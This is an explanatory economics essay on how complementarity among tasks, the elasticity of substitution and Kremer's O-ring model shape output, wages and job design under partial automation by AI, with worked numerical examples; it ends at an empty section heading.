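# Complementarity among tasks and weakest-link production under partial automation

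## Tasks, complements and the elasticity of substitution

Economists who study automation usually treat production as a list of tasks, which are units of work that go into a product. People can do a task, and so can machines once it has been automated. Automation seldom covers the whole list at once. Under partial automation, machines do some of the tasks and people do the others. In car plants, for example, robots do the spot-welding and spray-painting while people do much of the rest. Firms and whole economies are in much the same position.

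How much output partial automation adds depends partly on how good the machines are and partly on how well a large supply of the automated tasks can make up for a limited supply of the others. Where it makes up for them poorly, the tasks are complements, and a task that machines do not yet perform may limit the output of the whole process. Economists call such a task a weak link, or a bottleneck. For example, Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at enormous speed, yet someone must still decide which matrix to invert. AI may well take over that choice too, and wherever it does, another task will be the weak link.

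The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines become steadily more productive. In these models, if machines and people are hard to substitute for one another (low σ), the rising productivity leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged. If they are easy to substitute (high σ), it produces explosive growth, meaning growth whose rate keeps rising.

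### Production as a list of tasks

Joseph Zeira published a simple task model of automation in 1998. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, uses a version in which one unit of labor produces one unit of a task until the task becomes automatable. After that, one unit of capital (machines, software, equipment) can produce the same amount. Automation therefore moves tasks from labor to capital.

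In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) let capital and labor each have their own productivity at every task, and a firm uses whichever completes the task at the lower cost. Suppose a machine rents for $20 an hour and completes 40 units an hour, while a worker earns $30 an hour and completes 50. A unit costs 50 cents by machine and 60 cents by hand, so the firm automates even though the worker is faster. Better machines, cheaper machines or higher wages can each lead a firm to automate.

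Machines can take over more tasks, or they can get better at the tasks they already do. Only the first kind of progress changes the extent of automation. A faster computer running software that a firm already uses is an example of the second, and it doesn't change how tasks are divided between people and machines.

A model can keep the list of tasks fixed or let it grow. Jones and Tonetti keep it fixed and treat new technology as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a GPS-guided tractor. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, let the list grow, and in their framework new tasks shift work back towards labor. A fixed list is simpler when tasks are complements, because adding another indispensable step can easily lower output.

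### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs that buyers use when the inputs' relative price changes by 1 percent. If welding becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to inspection, and manufacturers respond by using 0.3 percent more welding for each unit of inspection, then σ is 0.3. *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* (de La Grandville and Solow, 2016) traces the idea to John Hicks's *Theory of Wages* (1932), where it was part of the theory of how income divides between capital and labor, but it applies equally well to two tasks.

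Most of the literature on weak links builds σ into one formula, the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and the αᵢ are weights, which sum to one, for the importance of each task. Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought the function into economics in 1961, according to *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020). The function is convenient because σ is the same at every mix of inputs, but Trammell and Korinek grant that the true elasticity may vary with the mix and drift over time. That caveat matters for mixes far from any that economists have observed, such as a thousand times more of one task and no more of another.

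Three values of σ serve as landmarks.

- **Perfect substitutes (σ approaches infinity).** The formula becomes a weighted sum, Y = Σ αᵢYᵢ. Only the total matters, and a buyer facing two such inputs takes whichever is cheaper for what it contributes.
- **Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1).** The formula becomes a product, Y = Y₁^α₁ × Y₂^α₂ × …, and each task's share of total cost stays fixed at its weight. Zeira's original model has this form.
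- **Leontief (σ = 0).** Output equals the smallest of the Yᵢ, and anything extra of the others goes to waste. Trammell and Korinek's illustrations are left and right shoes, and bicycle frames and wheels: with ten frames and twelve wheels a workshop can build six bicycles, and a thousand more frames would not get it to seven.

### A two-task example

Suppose a product needs two tasks, A and B, each with a weight of one half. Both tasks start with an output of 1, so total output is also 1, and each task accounts for half of total cost. Machines then multiply the output of task A by 10, and later by 1,000, while the output of task B stays at 1.

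When σ = 0.5, both exponents in the formula equal −1. After the tenfold improvement, Y = 1/(½ × 1/10 + ½ × 1) = 1/0.55, or about 1.82. After the thousandfold improvement, Y = 1/0.5005, or just under 2. The table gives results for other values of σ, along with task A's share of total cost, assuming each unit of a task is paid what the last unit adds to output.

| σ | Total output, A × 10 | Total output, A × 1,000 | Cost share of A, A × 10 | Cost share of A, A × 1,000 |
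|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 0.5% | 0.00001% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 9% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 31.6 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 266 | 76% | 97% |

The first tenfold improvement raises output in every row, though by very different amounts. The next hundredfold improvement multiplies output by about 61 at σ = 2 and by 10 at σ = 1. It adds only 10 percent at σ = 0.5 and 0.2 percent at σ = 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's baseline. At these two lower values, output is approaching a finite ceiling.

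A 1 percent improvement in task A, by contrast, would raise output by about half a percent in all four rows, because only the task's cost share matters for small changes. Small improvements therefore provide little evidence about σ, even though σ matters most for the very large improvements that people expect from AI. The example also holds task B fixed, whereas in practice some of the workers whom machines displace from task A would move into task B and raise its output.

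### Why one is the dividing line

The cost shares in the table depend on how prices respond to changes in supply. When the supply of A relative to B rises by 1 percent, the relative price of A has to fall by 1/σ percent for buyers to take up the extra supply. At σ = 2 the price falls by half a percent, so spending on A rises relative to spending on B. At σ = 0.5 the price falls by 2 percent, so relative spending on A falls even though buyers get more of it. At σ = 1 the price falls by 1 percent and relative spending stays the same. The ratio of the two cost shares is (α₁/α₂) × (Y₁/Y₂)^((σ−1)/σ), and the exponent changes sign at σ = 1. De La Grandville and Solow describe as standard the proposition that the faster-growing input gains or loses income share depending on the size of this elasticity.

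Trammell and Korinek note that food does not substitute well for other goods, and that people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods, by contrast, substitute well for handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their income on them as they became plentiful.

Computers look like food in this respect. A chip today holds some 50 million times as many transistors as a chip of the 1970s. Yet Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income going to computers and information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the dot-com years of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent. This pattern is expected when σ is below one. In the model of Aghion and colleagues, automating more tasks raises capital's share of income, while adding capital to tasks already automated lowers it. Computers surely took on new tasks after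 2000, which should have raised their share, so the fall is stronger evidence than it may first appear. A single series cannot determine σ, but this one is hard to reconcile with a value well above one.

The same line separates tasks that a producer can do without from tasks that are essential. At σ = 2, a producer with one unit of task A and none of task B still gets a quarter of a unit of output. At σ = 1 or below, the producer gets nothing. Cobb-Douglas production, where σ = 1, is the borderline case. Output is zero if any task is missing, but as long as there is some B, enough A can make up for any shortage of it. When σ is below one, A can make up for only part of a shortage, and Jones and Tonetti point out that even infinite output of some tasks leaves total production finite.

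Economists use the word "complements" in two senses. In the looser sense, two inputs are complements if more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. This holds in every row of the table. Even at σ = 2, the tenfold improvement in A roughly doubles what an extra unit of B adds to output. Weak links depend on the stricter sense, called "gross complements", which requires σ below one. Showing that AI makes some kind of human work more valuable is therefore not enough to show that this work will hold back growth.

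### Substitution within a task and across tasks

A model can treat machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task and still treat the tasks themselves as complements. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the output of a single task is a sum, Yᵢ = ψₖᵢKᵢ + ψₗᵢLᵢ, where Kᵢ and Lᵢ are the capital and labor used in the task and the ψ terms are their productivities. A machine can therefore replace a worker completely within the task, at a rate determined by these productivities. The task outputs then enter a CES function with σ below one, which makes the tasks complements.

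In the car plant, a robot that welds as well as a person replaces the welder. No quantity of welds makes up for a missing inspection, so cheaper welding makes each inspection worth more. In the two-task example at σ = 0.5, an extra unit of task B is worth half a unit of output at the start and about 1.65 units after A has grown tenfold. The same robot is thus a substitute for the welder and a complement to the inspector. Whether AI "replaces or complements" workers therefore depends on which workers and which tasks are being considered.

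Perfect substitution within a task is a simplification. Carpena and Galle (2026), in *The Labor Market Impact of Occupation-Specific Technical Change*, model occupations instead of tasks and allow any degree of substitution within and between them. One elasticity measures how readily machines replace workers within an occupation, and the other measures how much buyers shift to an occupation's output when its price falls. Better machines reduce the number of workers needed per unit of output, but they also lower the output's price and so raise sales. Wages in the occupation fall relative to wages elsewhere if the first elasticity is larger, and rise if the second is larger.

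The distinction also affects how to read the many published estimates of substitution between capital and labor, which measure something different from the σ of tasks. Jones and Tonetti explain that when wages rise relative to the cost of machines, firms use somewhat fewer worker-hours across the tasks that people do, and they also shift some of those tasks to machines. The second response makes capital and labor look more substitutable than the tasks are, so an estimate of the capital-labor elasticity is an upper bound on σ, at least in their model.

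Besides substitution between capital and labor, σ can describe substitution among the tasks in a production process, among the sectors that consumers buy from, or among the intermediate inputs, such as steel and electricity, that firms buy from one another. These are different elasticities, and evidence about one does not establish the values of the others.

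## Multiplicative quality and the O-ring production function

The CES formula combines quantities, such as the number of welds and the number of inspections. Tasks also depend on one another through quality, since one botched step can waste good work on all the others. Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a production function to model this dependence. It is named after the O-rings, the seals whose failure in cold weather destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of components.

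### The production function

Expected output in Kremer's model is

E(y) = k^α × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB

Here n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α is capital's share of income, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital when workers do every task perfectly. The term qᵢ is the skill of the worker at task i, which Kremer defines as the average share of the product's maximum value that remains after the task. A q of 0.95 can describe a worker who ruins one product in twenty, or one who always reduces its value by 5 percent.

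Kremer's most important assumption is that, within a production line, several mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. This departs from the common practice of measuring skill in "efficiency units", under which two workers who are each half as productive as a third can do the third one's job. A restaurant that needs an excellent chef, for example, gains little from a pair of middling ones. A firm can still expand by opening a second line. Kremer also assumes that each task takes one worker, that workers' mistakes are independent and, at first, that technology fixes the number of tasks.

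Small differences in skill compound quickly. Collins (2013) calculates in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that with ten tasks at a quality of 0.95, the product keeps about 60 percent of its value (0.95¹⁰). At 0.99 it keeps about 90 percent, so workers who are 4 percent better produce about 50 percent more. With a hundred tasks, these shares fall to 0.6 percent and 37 percent. If nine out of ten workers are perfect and the tenth fails half the time, output halves.

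### Why firms match workers of similar skill

Suppose a firm hires a slightly better worker for task i. The gain in output per unit of extra skill is

∂y/∂qᵢ = k^α × nB × (the product of all the other q's)

Raising one worker's skill increases output more when the coworkers are better, so the cross-derivative of output with respect to two workers' skills is positive. Firms with the best workers in the other tasks therefore bid the most for a good worker in the remaining one.

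If capital and the constants are ignored, the output of a firm with two tasks is the product of its two workers' q. Two such firms hire from four workers, two with a q of 0.9 and two with a q of 0.5. A firm that already employs a 0.9 worker gains 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 by filling its second post with a 0.9 worker instead of a 0.5 worker. A firm that employs a 0.5 worker gains only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the first firm outbids it. The matched teams then produce 0.81 and 0.25, or 1.06 in total, compared with 0.90 from two mixed teams producing 0.45 each.

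The result depends on the sign of the cross-derivative. Kremer's counterexample is an aircraft with a backup pilot. A good backup is worth most when the first pilot is poor, so the best assignment pairs the strongest pilots with the weakest. *Sorting with Teams* (2021) analyzes production of this type and finds that more productive firms still get better teams, though not necessarily teams in which every member is better.

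### Why wages rise so steeply

Because everyone in a firm has the same skill in equilibrium, all the q's are equal. A firm will pay for extra skill up to the value of what it adds, so the slope of the wage schedule is

dw/dq = n × q^(n−1) × B × k^α

Firms also choose their capital. They rent more until the last unit adds just its rental price r to output, which gives

k = (α × n × B × qⁿ / r)^(1/(1−α))

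Capital therefore rises with the power n/(1−α) of skill. Careful teams get more equipment because they waste less of what it produces. Putting this expression for k into the wage equation makes the slope proportional to q^(n/(1−α) − 1), and integrating gives

w(q) = (1−α) × B × qⁿ × k^α, which is proportional to q^(n/(1−α))

The constant of integration is zero because firms earn no profit in equilibrium, and a worker who spoils everything earns nothing.

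With ten tasks and α equal to one third, the exponent is 15. Workers with a q of 0.99 then earn about 1.86 times as much as workers with a q of 0.95. Fewer mistakes account for a factor of 1.51, and additional capital accounts for the remaining factor of 1.23.

### Late stages and complex products

Kremer extends the model from simultaneous tasks to production in stages, where workers can spot a ruined item and stop working on it. A mistake near the end destroys more value than one near the beginning. If the output of an early stage sells for $10 and that of a late stage for $100, a worker whose success rate is 4 percentage points higher saves 40 cents per item at the early stage and $4 at the late one. The best workers therefore take the last stages. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt then painted the face and hands.

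Firms may also choose how complex a product to make. Suppose that B(n), the value of output per task when nobody makes a mistake, rises with the number of tasks n at a diminishing rate. Adding a task raises this value by a proportion B′(n)/B(n), but the added chance of a mistake lowers expected value by a proportion −log q. The firm adds tasks until these proportions are equal. If B(n) grows with the square root of n, for instance, a team with a q of 0.95 chooses about 10 tasks and a team with a q of 0.99 about 50. Both teams lose roughly 39 percent of their product's value to mistakes, because the better team uses its entire advantage to make a more complex product.

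Splitting a job into smaller pieces does not raise n in this sense. Kremer notes that one can describe a waiter as doing a single task with a q of 0.97, or as taking the order, serving the food and collecting the bill, each with a q of about 0.99. Either way, the probability that no mistake ruins the product is about 0.97.

Weak links can also discourage people from acquiring skills. If quality halves in two tasks, such as machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75 percent, and so does the reward for being better at any of the other tasks. People who do those tasks then have less reason to study. When employers can't observe skill perfectly, a worker's pay also depends on how well educated potential coworkers are. Small differences in school quality or taxes between two countries can then grow into large differences in skill.

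### What the evidence can distinguish

Kremer offers ten stylized facts in support of the model. Some concern the steepness of wages. Income per person in the United States was about twenty times that in Bangladesh, and income distributions have a long upper tail. Others concern matching. Secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks, firms in the same industry differ in the quality of their workers and products, and firms turn some applicants away instead of hiring them at a lower wage. The staged version fits the high pay of diamond cutters and others who handle valuable inputs. It also fits the large share of farming and other primary production in poor countries' output. Agriculture made up 19 percent of GDP in El Salvador and 3 percent in Canada, though El Salvador had a twelfth as much arable land per person. Rich countries also make more complicated products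 and have larger firms, and larger firms pay more.

Kremer concedes that each fact may have other causes and argues only that together they make the function empirically relevant. That is fair, but the facts are weaker evidence for this model over its rivals. Pressure for equal treatment within a firm, or a share of a lucrative industry's profits, could also raise a bank secretary's pay. Kremer also cites a study of early twentieth-century textile mills, in which one New England operative did as much work as nearly six Greek or Indian ones on the same equipment. This is evidence against the view that capital explains the gap, but it fits the efficiency-unit view of skill at least as well, since in that view one good worker equals several others.

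In the O-ring formula, complementarity leads firms to match similar workers, but the steep rise in wages with skill depends on increasing returns to team quality. Suppose the product of the ten qualities enters output with an exponent of 1/20 instead of 1. The cross-derivative is still positive, so firms still match similar workers, but a team at 0.99 now produces only about 2 percent more than a team at 0.95, not 51 percent more. Kremer acknowledges that under such decreasing returns, differences in skill lead to smaller differences in wages, and a symmetric distribution of skill produces an income distribution with a long lower tail. Freund (2024), in *Superstar Teams*, likewise attributes many of Kremer's key results to increasing returns to team quality. If large income gaps are evidence for any part of the model, they are therefore evidence for these increasing returns, and only weak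 evidence for complementarity alone.

The O-ring model also has trouble explaining wages within countries. Skill differences go with modest wage differences within a country but enormous productivity differences between countries, whereas in a pure O-ring economy wages would rise steeply with skill in both settings. Garett Jones's *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector* addresses this by adding jobs in which two mediocre workers produce as much as one excellent worker. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed Kremer's paper in their podcast episode *The classic model that shows why AI exposure could increase wages* (2026). Before going through the model, they gave 60 to 70 percent odds that close complementarity is the main reason for productivity and wage differences between firms, and 25 to 30 percent odds that it is the main reason for gaps between countries. They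 changed these estimates little afterward. The estimates are informed guesses, but the doubt about countries seems right, since institutions and natural resources are obvious rival explanations.

Direct evidence on coworkers is better and suggests that the production technology varies by industry. Freund uses German records that link workers to employers and finds that coworkers' talents complement each other more in industries with complex tasks, such as architecture and chemicals, than in furniture-making or accommodation. Talented people in the complex industries also cluster together more. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2021), in *Skill complementarity in production technology*, find that firms in some Danish manufacturing industries profit from hiring people of similar ability, while in others a wider spread of skill is associated with higher productivity.

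Even a clear matching pattern can mislead economists about the production technology, however. Adhvaryu, Bassi and colleagues (2023), in *No Line Left Behind*, used more than three years of daily productivity data from six Indian garment factories and found that better workers tended to work under worse line managers, with a correlation of −0.16. Kremer's model predicts the opposite pattern, yet the paper's estimates of the technology imply that pairing the best workers with the best managers would have raised output by 1 to 4 percent. The firm instead sent strong workers to slow lines, at least partly because a late order could lose it a major buyer.

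### Complementary qualities and complementary quantities

Economists often cite the O-ring model as an example of very low substitution between tasks. *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links in the Theory of Economic Development* (Charles Jones, 2010) treats it as the extreme case in which inputs combine in Leontief fashion, and *Competitive Many-to-One Matching* (2026) likens the weakest-link end of its formula to Kremer's O-ring model. That description is accurate for the number of workers, since each production line needs one worker per task.

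It is not accurate for quality. Taking logarithms of Kremer's function gives

log E(y) = α log k + log q₁ + log q₂ + … + log qₙ + log nB

The logarithms of the qualities add up, as in any Cobb-Douglas function, so the elasticity of substitution between the qualities of two tasks is one. A 1 percent improvement in any task raises output by 1 percent, however badly the other tasks are done. The table compares the O-ring product with two rules that have an elasticity below one and weight the ten tasks equally.

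| Rule for combining ten qualities | All at 0.95 | Nine at 0.95, one at 0.5 | Nine at 1, one at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-ring product (σ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| CES with σ = 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Minimum (σ = 0) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the tenth task at 0.5, perfecting the nine good tasks raises output by 59 percent under the O-ring rule but not at all under the minimum rule. The O-ring figures are low because every task has an exponent of one, so the losses from ten slightly flawed tasks compound in full, whereas the weights in the CES rule sum to one. Flaws therefore reduce O-ring output so sharply because of increasing returns to quality, not a low σ.

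Output in Kremer's model is limited because no task can preserve more than all of the product's value. A task at 0.95 can improve by at most about 5 percent, and if nine of ten tasks are perfect, output can't exceed the share of value that the tenth preserves. Without this cap on task quality, output would have no ceiling, as is usual with Cobb-Douglas production. Under the CES rule with σ = 0.5, output would still have a ceiling. If the tenth task stayed at 0.5, output could never pass 5, however good the other nine became. Kremer lets q exceed one in the part of the paper on education, where it makes no difference to the argument.

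The cap applies only to quality. If a new machine doubles B, output doubles even if workers make as many mistakes as before. Multiplicative quality therefore can't show by itself that scarce human work will hold back an economy with abundant machines. That result requires σ below one between quantities of tasks. Matching can't show it either, because matching requires complements only in the looser sense, which σ above one allows. Kremer's function is more informative about jobs in which one person divides a fixed amount of time and attention among several tasks. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies it to machines in this way.

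## Automating some of the tasks in a job

In Kremer's model, each worker does a single task. Most jobs combine several, so a machine that takes over one task leaves the worker more time for the rest. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, one worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, whose qualities multiply as in Kremer's formula. A machine performs any task it takes over at a given quality.

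### Moving time to the remaining tasks

The newsletter aleximas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out a simple version of the model. A job has n equally important tasks, the worker has h hours, and the quality of a task is a times the hours spent on it. Because the qualities multiply, the worker does best by dividing the hours equally, and output is

(ah/n)ⁿ

The firm can also rent a machine for any task, at a cost of r, which does the task at quality θ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker has h/(n−k) hours for each of the others, and output becomes

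θᵏ × (ah/(n−k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the job has four tasks, the worker has eight hours, and each hour spent on a task adds 0.5 to its quality. Before automation, the worker spends two hours on each task, so each has a quality of 1, though quality has no upper limit. The table shows output for machines of four different qualities.

| Tasks automated | Hours per remaining task | Quality of remaining tasks | Output, θ = 0.5 | Output, θ = 1 | Output, θ = 2 | Output, θ = 4 |
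|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 4.74 | 9.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 256 |
| 4 | – | – | 0.06 | 1 | 16 | 256 |

A machine that equals the worker at one task (θ = 1) more than doubles output. The worker can spend the freed time on the other three tasks, which raises the quality of each by a third and multiplies output by (4/3)³, or about 2.37. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents and can take more care over strategy.

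Automating a task can raise output even if the machine does it worse than the worker did. The two formulas imply that automating k tasks raises output whenever θ exceeds the worker's original quality multiplied by ((n−k)/n)^((n−k)/k). For one task out of four, this factor is 0.42, so output rises if the machine's quality is more than about 42% of the worker's original quality.

That figure depends heavily on the assumption that quality rises in proportion to time. If quality rose only with the square root of time, the machine would need to be 65 percent as good as the worker, and if extra time made no difference, it would need to be just as good. In *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), where each worker brings a fixed amount of labor to each task, workers use a machine only if it does the task better than they do.

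The worker also needs room to improve. Suppose that quality can't exceed 1, as in most of Kremer's paper, and that the worker starts at 0.9 on all four tasks, so output is 0.66. Even if the freed time makes the other three tasks perfect, output rises only if the machine's quality exceeds 0.66, or 73 percent of the worker's. For a worker who starts at 0.99, the machine must be 97 percent as good. The focus mechanism should therefore be strongest in jobs that people do badly for lack of time, and weak in jobs they already do almost perfectly.

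### When freed time goes elsewhere

Workers may not move their time to the tasks where it would add the most value. In *Reorganizing Work Inside the Firm*, Brandimarti, Minni and colleagues (2026) studied a large Latin American bank that introduced a mobile app in 2018. The app sped up routine business such as opening accounts and issuing debit cards, and the bank hoped that its account managers would spend the saved time on complex products. Output per worker rose by roughly 20 percent, but the account managers used the time to handle a larger number of routine transactions.

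The employees moved toward lending to small and medium-sized firms only after January 2021, when the bank began assigning them these loans and judging their performance mainly on this lending. Long-serving employees changed more slowly than others. The case shows that better use of freed time can depend on what the employer measures and rewards. It doesn't show that workers always need new instructions, because the bank had also rewarded staff for transactions made through the app, which gave them a reason to stay with routine products.

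Workers also prefer some tasks to others. Gans's *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* models a firm that can set a minimum time for each task but can't stop workers from spending longer on the tasks they enjoy. Limiting that time gives the firm an additional reason to automate the enjoyable tasks. Two jobs with identical payroll records can also differ in how long people work and on which tasks, so wage data alone can't show whether workers spent the time freed by automation on the weak link.

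### Why firms automate tasks in bundles

When tasks are separable, a firm can choose the cheaper of a machine and a worker for each task. In the O-ring job, it must also consider the other tasks, because the value of automating one depends on who does the others and how well. With machines of quality 2 in the table, automating one task adds 3.74 to output, a second adds 11.26 and a third adds 16. Automating the fourth then lowers output by 16, because it replaces a worker who could spend the whole day on that task.

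Firms may therefore adopt several machines at once. Suppose each machine has a quality of 1 and rents for 1.4 units of output. One machine adds only 1.37, so it isn't worth renting alone. Two machines together add 3 and cost 2.8, so a firm gains by renting both.

Gradual improvement in the machines leads to the same kind of jump. At this rent, the firm uses no machines until their quality reaches about 0.975. It then automates two tasks together, and output rises from 1 to 3.8. It doesn't automate a third until quality reaches about 1.23. At the first threshold, the extra output only just covers the rent, so a firm can suddenly change how it works without its profit jumping too.

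Learning can also be a reason to bundle related tasks. In the model in *Workflows and Automation*, doing one task makes a worker more productive at related ones, so workers keep doing some tasks that machines could do because the practice helps them with the tasks that machines can't. Automating the first few tasks in a closely related group therefore adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

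### When pay rises and when it falls

Gans and Goldfarb find that labor income can rise under partial automation, because good machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. The four-task job shows how large this effect can be. Suppose firms compete for workers and will pay up to the difference between what they earn with a worker and what they could earn without one. Each machine again rents for 1.4.

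Without machines, the worker earns 1. With machines of quality 1, the firm automates two tasks, produces 4 and pays 2.8 in rent, which leaves up to 1.2 for the worker. With machines of quality 2, it automates three tasks and has 27.8 left after rent. It could earn 10.4 by automating all four tasks instead, so it will pay the worker at most the difference, 17.4. This maximum peaks at 28.4 when machine quality is 3. At quality 4, a machine does the last task as well as a worker who spends all day on it, so the maximum falls to 1.4, the rent the firm saves by not using a fourth machine.

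Pay rises while better machines mainly increase the value of the worker's last task. It starts to fall before machines match the worker at that task, once they become a close replacement. Even before pay falls, workers may not receive the gain. If many people can do the job equally well, what they could earn elsewhere will set the wage, and the benefit will go to the firm or its customers.

A similar reversal can occur across a whole economy. In one scenario in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), σ is 0.2 and capital is ten times as abundant as labor. Wages rise until machines do about 80 percent of tasks, and then fall by about 85 percent. Rising pay during partial automation therefore doesn't guarantee that further automation will also help workers.

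Pay per worker can also rise while the number of jobs falls. In an example from aleximas, ten workers each make one calculator a day, and then their productivity rises tenfold. If customers want no more calculators, the firm dismisses nine of the ten workers. Employment can grow if the elasticity of demand is above one, meaning that a 1 percent fall in price raises sales by more than 1 percent.

The effects on wages and employment also depend on which kind of task machines take over. Gans summarizes work on this by the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson. When software removes routine bookkeeping from an accounting clerk's job, the remaining problem-solving requires more expertise, so wages may rise while fewer people qualify. If technology instead removes the part of a job that requires the most expertise, more people can do what remains, so employment may rise while wages fall. The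 four-task example doesn't show this difference because all its tasks are alike.

### The problem with averaging exposure

Economists often measure how much AI could affect an occupation by scoring each task and averaging the scores. In *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), for instance, Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as directly exposed if a language model could cut the time it takes by at least half. They estimated that about 19 percent of US workers could see half or more of their tasks affected. The measure shows where AI might be useful. As the aleximas article notes, the researchers never claimed that it showed how many jobs would disappear, but many readers have taken it that way.

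Gans and Goldfarb argue that indices that add up automation risk task by task overstate displacement when tasks are complements, because automating some tasks raises the value of human work on the rest. In the four-task job, automating two tasks gives an exposure of 50 percent, and with machines of quality 1 it quadruples output per worker. If buyers will take one unit of higher quality in place of several ordinary ones, and want no more output in total, the firm needs only a quarter of its workers, so displacement is larger than the index suggests. Complementarity does make the index unreliable, but whether the index overstates or understates displacement also depends on demand.

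Averages also don't show how many tasks are left to automate before a job is fully automated. Suppose automating a task costs $10 million. If the worker still has 19 other tasks to do, the firm gains some productivity but keeps paying a salary. If it is the only task left, the firm saves the whole salary. Firms therefore have a stronger incentive to automate jobs with few tasks. On this basis, the aleximas article argues, as a forecast rather than a finding, that long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, may be at greater risk than management consultants, who have higher exposure scores.

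### Chains of neighboring tasks

The order of tasks also matters. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of tasks (they call them steps), all of which the firm must complete. A worker can do a task by hand or have AI do it and then check the result. When AI does several tasks in a row, which the paper calls an AI chain, the worker checks only the last result and spends no time on the earlier tasks.

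When AI performs a chain of tasks, the worker checks only the last one and repeats the whole chain until it works. AI succeeds at each task with some probability. If prompting and checking the last task takes t minutes per attempt, the expected time for the chain is t divided by the product of all the success probabilities. Adding a task to the chain requires no additional check, but it makes each attempt more likely to fail.

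| Task | Time by hand | Time per AI attempt | Chance of success | Expected time with AI, task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each task is assigned separately, the first two are quicker by hand and the third is quicker with AI, for a total time of 35.4. A chain of all three takes only 4/(0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. The firm therefore gives AI the second task even though AI usually fails at it, because doing it by hand would break the chain and force the worker to do or check the slow first task separately. Without the first task, the worker would do the second by hand.

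This result relies on quick and accurate checking. AI fails in about three out of four attempts at the whole chain, and the model assumes that checking the final result reveals every failure. If checking the chain's output took more than about 2.3 times as long as checking the third task alone, the advantage would disappear. The model also treats attempts as independent, but an AI system that fails because it misunderstands a task may well fail again in the same way. Chains should therefore work better for tasks like writing code that must pass a thorough test than for tasks like writing research reports, where an early error can remain hidden.

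Whether AI is worth using in a job can depend on the order of the tasks. Demirer and colleagues consider a job with two tasks that are easy for AI and two that are hard. If easy and hard tasks alternate, the worker does all four by hand, which takes 28 units of time. If the easy tasks are next to each other, AI does both in a chain, and the total time falls to about 24. An exposure index would give both versions of the job the same score.

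Small improvements in AI can also change how a job is organized in this model. In another example, AI succeeds at an easy task with probability α and at a hard one with probability α¹¹, where α measures the quality of AI. The worker does both tasks by hand when α is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easy task, and above 0.92 it does both in a chain. Raising α from 0.89 to 0.92 reduces the total time by about 1 percent, while raising it from 0.92 to 0.95 reduces it by 28 percent. The total time falls without a jump at the threshold, but it falls much faster above it.

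Over a longer period, firms can change which tasks each job includes. A broad job requires a worker with many skills, whom the firm must pay the full rate even for simple tasks. Narrow jobs avoid this expense but require hand-offs, where one worker explains the state of the work to the next. AI reduces both the skill that a broad job requires and the cost of a hand-off, so Demirer and colleagues make no general prediction about whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

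In an example from the paper's February version, one worker does a short task that needs a lot of skill, and another does a long task that needs little. Once α passes 0.77, the firm chains both tasks and keeps only the less skilled worker, who checks the final result. AI still fails at the skilled task in about four out of five attempts, but repeated attempts cost less than the expert. A person who does a weak-link task is therefore safe only while the firm can't replace them with many cheap AI attempts and a cheap check.

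To test the model, Demirer and colleagues matched about 18,000 tasks in more than 850 US occupations to records of how people used Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used a language model to order the tasks. They also studied a second sample, of business processes whose order practitioners had documented. In both samples, the tasks that people did with AI were next to each other more often than they would be by chance. People used AI for a smaller share of the work where the tasks exposed to AI were more scattered.

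In the February version, a task was 4 to 13 percentage points more likely to be done with AI if a neighboring task was too. The lower figures come from comparisons between similar tasks or within related occupations. Demirer and colleagues do not claim that these correlations are causal. People who have Claude open for one task may keep using it for the next. The average chain was only 1.45 tasks long, though the usage data date from 2025 or earlier, and more reliable models can sustain longer chains.

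### Tasks that few people can do

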